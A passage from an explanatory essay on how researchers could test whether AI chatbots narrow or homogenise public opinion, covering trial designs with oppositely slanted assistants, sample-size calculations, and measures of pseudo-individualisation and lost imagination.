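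Manski also noted that people may feel more pressure to conform when those around them agree with one another. A chatbot that narrowed opinion among its users might therefore put more pressure on their neighbours to conform, even if it did not shift the average opinion. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) adds that similar people tend to mix and that they experience the same events, which would make neighbours alike even if they never spoke.

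One way to separate the influence of friends from that of shared background is to study people whose friends don't all know each other, a method *Networks* (2016) credits to Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin. If a farmer talks to a teacher and the teacher talks to a nurse, but the farmer never meets the nurse, the nurse's opinions can reach the farmer only through the teacher. Researchers need to know who talks to whom to use this method, and few studies of AI have that information.

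Randomising twice is more reliable. In a randomised saturation design, researchers randomly choose what share of each community receives a treatment, then which members receive it. They might give an assistant to nobody in some towns, a fifth of people in others and four-fifths in the rest. If non-users in the four-fifths towns differ from people in the towns without the assistant, the assistant must have affected them through other people. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) develops tests for experiments of this kind.

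The usual analysis of a trial across towns assumes that the towns do not influence one another, as *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) sets out. This is doubtful because towns share national newspapers and the web. Such a trial would measure the effect of extra local use of AI, but would miss any effect AI-written articles had already had on every town.

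### What each position predicts

Once researchers have dealt with these problems, the four positions still predict different results. Independent evidence here means evidence that people get from a source other than their chatbot.

| Position | Spread within a group using one model | Difference between groups using different models | Response to independent evidence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
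| Culture industry | Falls, towards the model's view | Groups separate if the models' views differ | Weak when it contradicts the model | Lasts, and grows with use |
| Active audiences | Hardly changes, except on obscure subjects | Small beside differences between circles of friends | Depends on people's friends and purposes | Fades as people talk to others |
| Shared evidence | Falls, but no further than with varied sources | None if the models are accurate | Strong, and similar in every group | Lasts until better evidence arrives |
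| AI drives people apart | Rises, or falls only within each camp | Small beside differences between users of one model | People accept what suits their side | Lasts while the chatbot keeps agreeing |

A feedback loop could also produce a shared belief that resists correction, though it fits none of these rows neatly. Researchers can exclude the loop from a trial by using assistants that do not learn from the participants.

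### Two assistants with opposite slants

If opinions become less spread out among one model's users, both the culture-industry thesis and the shared-evidence account could explain it. To tell the two apart, researchers can turn the example of the two dam chatbots into a real trial, randomly assigning residents to an assistant that favours a score of 3 or one that favours 7. Each group would start with an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Both assistants would also show their users the engineers' records, which support a score of 6. Everyone would move a quarter of the way to whatever target they accept (w = 0.25).

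| What people follow | Users of the assistant favouring 3 | Users of the assistant favouring 7 | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Mean 4.5, standard deviation 1.5 | Mean 5.5, standard deviation 1.5 | 1 |
| The evidence | Mean 5.25, standard deviation 1.5 | Mean 5.25, standard deviation 1.5 | 0 |
| Both equally | Mean 4.9, standard deviation 1.5 | Mean 5.4, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.5 |

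The standard deviation falls to 1.5 in every row, so it can't distinguish the explanations. The gap between the averages can.

Two further groups would make the test much stronger. One would have no assistant, which would reveal any narrowing caused by events, repeated questions or the scale. In the other, each person would be randomly assigned one of the two assistants, so the group as a whole would have a varied supply. By the variance formula for targets that differ between people, this second group's variance would be 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 4 = 2.5, a standard deviation of 1.58.

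Any advice that doesn't depend on a person's existing view tends to pull extreme opinions inwards, even if different people get different advice. The group with different assistants has therefore converged almost as much as the group with a single assistant. Only the further fall in the spread of opinions from 1.58 to 1.5, about a sixth of the total, comes from sharing an assistant. Most studies that found convergence after people used a chatbot would have counted the whole fall from 2 to 1.5.

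A month later, the same groups could all read an outside inspection that supports a score of 8, to test how they respond to independent evidence. If people without an assistant move halfway, from 5 to 6.5, the slanted assistants' users should also move halfway, from 4.5 to 6.25 and from 5.5 to 6.75, which would halve the gap. If those users move only a quarter of the way, the assistants have made them harder to correct. A final survey several months later, with no further use of the assistants, would measure whether the effects last.

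Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came close to this design. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, without telling them. Participants discussed little-known topics and divided a city's budget between four services. On the budget, both parties moved towards their assistant's slant. Democrats with the conservative assistant, for instance, cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5.

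Whether the parties drew closer probably depended on the topic. Compared with the neutral assistant, the conservative one increased Democrats' support for conservative proposals such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve. It had no detectable effect on Republicans, who may have had little room to increase their support, so the parties probably drew closer. On liberal proposals such as more multifamily housing, it reduced both parties' support by about the same amount, which would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. Fisher and colleagues analysed these shifts but not the spread of opinions. Their neutral assistant also moved both parties towards the liberal proposals, so it is not equivalent to a control group without a chatbot.

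Participants should not know about the slant until the end. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they had been warned that it favoured the other party. Hiding the slant creates an ethical problem, which researchers can reduce by choosing low-stakes subjects and letting people withdraw their data afterwards. Nobody withdrew from the study by Fisher and colleagues. Hiding the slant would also overstate the influence of companies whose politics are well known.

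A single session would tell researchers little about habits, so the assistants should resemble those people already use. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. Participants could then keep using their usual chatbot for months while the researchers controlled its slant on one subject.

### Why existing chatbots are a weak test

Giving one group ChatGPT and another group a rival would be much easier, but existing models are too alike. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters, and every model fell on the Democratic side of the voters' scale. Three families of open models were close to the centre before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and moved left afterwards. Models trained in similar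 ways will probably keep sharing a slant.

If one chatbot favours a score of 7 for the dam and its rival favours 6.8, their users will average 5.5 and 5.45. Researchers would need about 14,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. A smaller study would probably find no difference, and that result would fit equally well whether the chatbots had no influence, had the same influence, or passed on the same facts. Hewitt and colleagues found hardly any differences between six companies' models, so their result does not show which of these explanations is right.

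Aldahoul and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing, for each subject, the models that leaned furthest in each direction. They had 1,523 people hold three-minute conversations with the models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. When the researchers told the models to argue for a side, liberal or conservative, people moved towards that side. When the same models simply discussed the subject, they had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out any effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

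This is evidence against a strong influence from the slant of ordinary chatbots, at least in one short conversation. It is weak evidence about convergence, because participants could only support or oppose each proposal. If answers are scored 0 or 1, a rise in support from 50% to 60% lowers the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.49, regardless of any change in how strongly people hold their views.

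### How many people it takes

Researchers need far more people to detect a change in spread than to detect a typical shift in the average. If opinions follow a bell curve, then:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here r is the ratio of the two standard deviations and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall of 5%, r is 0.95, ln r is −0.051 and the formula gives about 3,000 people per group.

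Detecting a fall in spread from 2 to 1.5 would take only about 95 people per group, and detecting the one-point gap between the two assistants' users would take about 35. A small trial could therefore show that people follow their supplier. The effect of uniformity itself is much harder to detect, because the difference between 1.58 and 1.5 is about 5%. Conlon and Schwardmann's results would imply a fall in overall spread of the same size if nothing else changed. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 participants but divided them among 12 topics, so only about 250 people discussed each one. They gained some precision by averaging over 65 proposals.

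Randomising whole communities raises the number further, because people in the same town resemble one another and each adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of participants in each town and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another on whatever the study measures. For spread, that is a person's squared distance from the average. With 100 participants per town and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 3, so each group needs 9,000 people from 90 towns. Adding more people in the same towns would help less than adding towns.

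### Measuring surface variety and imagination

Two of the five predictions drawn from Adorno and Horkheimer need their own measures. One is that surface variety hides sameness. Researchers could measure this by turning Adorno's substitution test into a score. They would collect a chatbot's replies to many people who had asked about the dam, and ask each person how personal their reply felt. They would then remove names and greetings and have each person rate the usefulness of their own reply and one written for somebody else, without knowing which was which. If people rate their own reply 8 out of 10 and the other 7.8, the personalisation adds 0.2 points. Pseudo-individualisation would mean that replies feel personal but are almost as useful when swapped.

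This score needs a human baseline, because an engineer who answered the same letters might also repeat herself. Researchers could ask several engineers to reply to the same people and compare the loss from swapping their replies. A panel including supporters and opponents of the dam could decide beforehand which arguments count as different. Blind readers, like those in the study by Röttger and colleagues, could then rate arguments and tone separately to show whether the replies differ mainly in tone.

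The other prediction is that people lose the capacity to imagine alternatives. *Reactive Writers* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes some evidence that AI help can hinder people's ideas while they write. A lasting loss would have to appear when they work without AI. To test for one, researchers could ask the same people every few months to list, without AI, ways to protect the town from flooding.

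Researchers should count each person's ideas and also calculate the effective number of options across the whole group. If five people each list the same three options, the group has three, but if no two lists overlap, it has 15. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in the answers that Xu and Malkin flagged as AI-written. Each of those answers covered more themes than a typical human answer, but as a set they were more alike.

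Long-term users might produce fewer options because they make less effort, or because they no longer read about rivers and so know less about them, rather than because their imagination is weaker. To test this, researchers could pay some participants for each additional workable idea and give others a short factual briefing. If payment restores the number of options, the users had been making less effort. If the briefing restores it, they lacked knowledge, as Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of eroding knowledge would suggest. Only a gap that remained in both groups would point to the loss of imagination that Adorno feared.

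### What would count against the thesis

The thesis would be seriously weakened if people used the two slanted assistants for months without knowing about the slant and both groups ended up with the same opinions. It would also be weakened if a trial large enough to detect a difference found that one assistant for everybody narrowed opinion no more than a mixture of assistants did. If swapped replies were plainly less useful, that would count against pseudo-individualisation. A wide range of ideas among long-term users working alone would count against the claim about imagination.

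Defenders of the thesis could fairly reply that a few months is too short, since Adorno expected the effects to build up over years. But they should say in advance how long would be enough, and predict that the gap between the two groups will grow from one survey to the next. If the gap stayed the same or shrank while people kept using the assistants, a longer trial would be unlikely to support the claim.

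They could also reply that everyone in the trial already lives among AI-mediated content, so two assistants change only a small part of what people meet. The figures for web pages and newspapers partly support this. But AI text was rare on the web before 2023, so if it homogenises opinion, the range of opinion should have narrowed more since then on the subjects where AI text has grown most than on others. Surveys that have asked the public the same questions for decades could test this, although events that affect everyone and AI-written answers would complicate the comparison.

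A third reply is that scores for the dam would not show whether people had come to think about issues in the same categories. To test this, researchers could keep both assistants neutral about the dam but have one always organise its answers under cost and safety, and the other under ownership and fairness. Months later, participants would explain in their own words, without AI, what the town should consider before building anything. If the two groups raised different considerations, each following its assistant's headings, the thesis would have strong support even if their scores were as varied as before. If they raised the same ones, defenders of the thesis could not appeal to hidden agreement about what matters.
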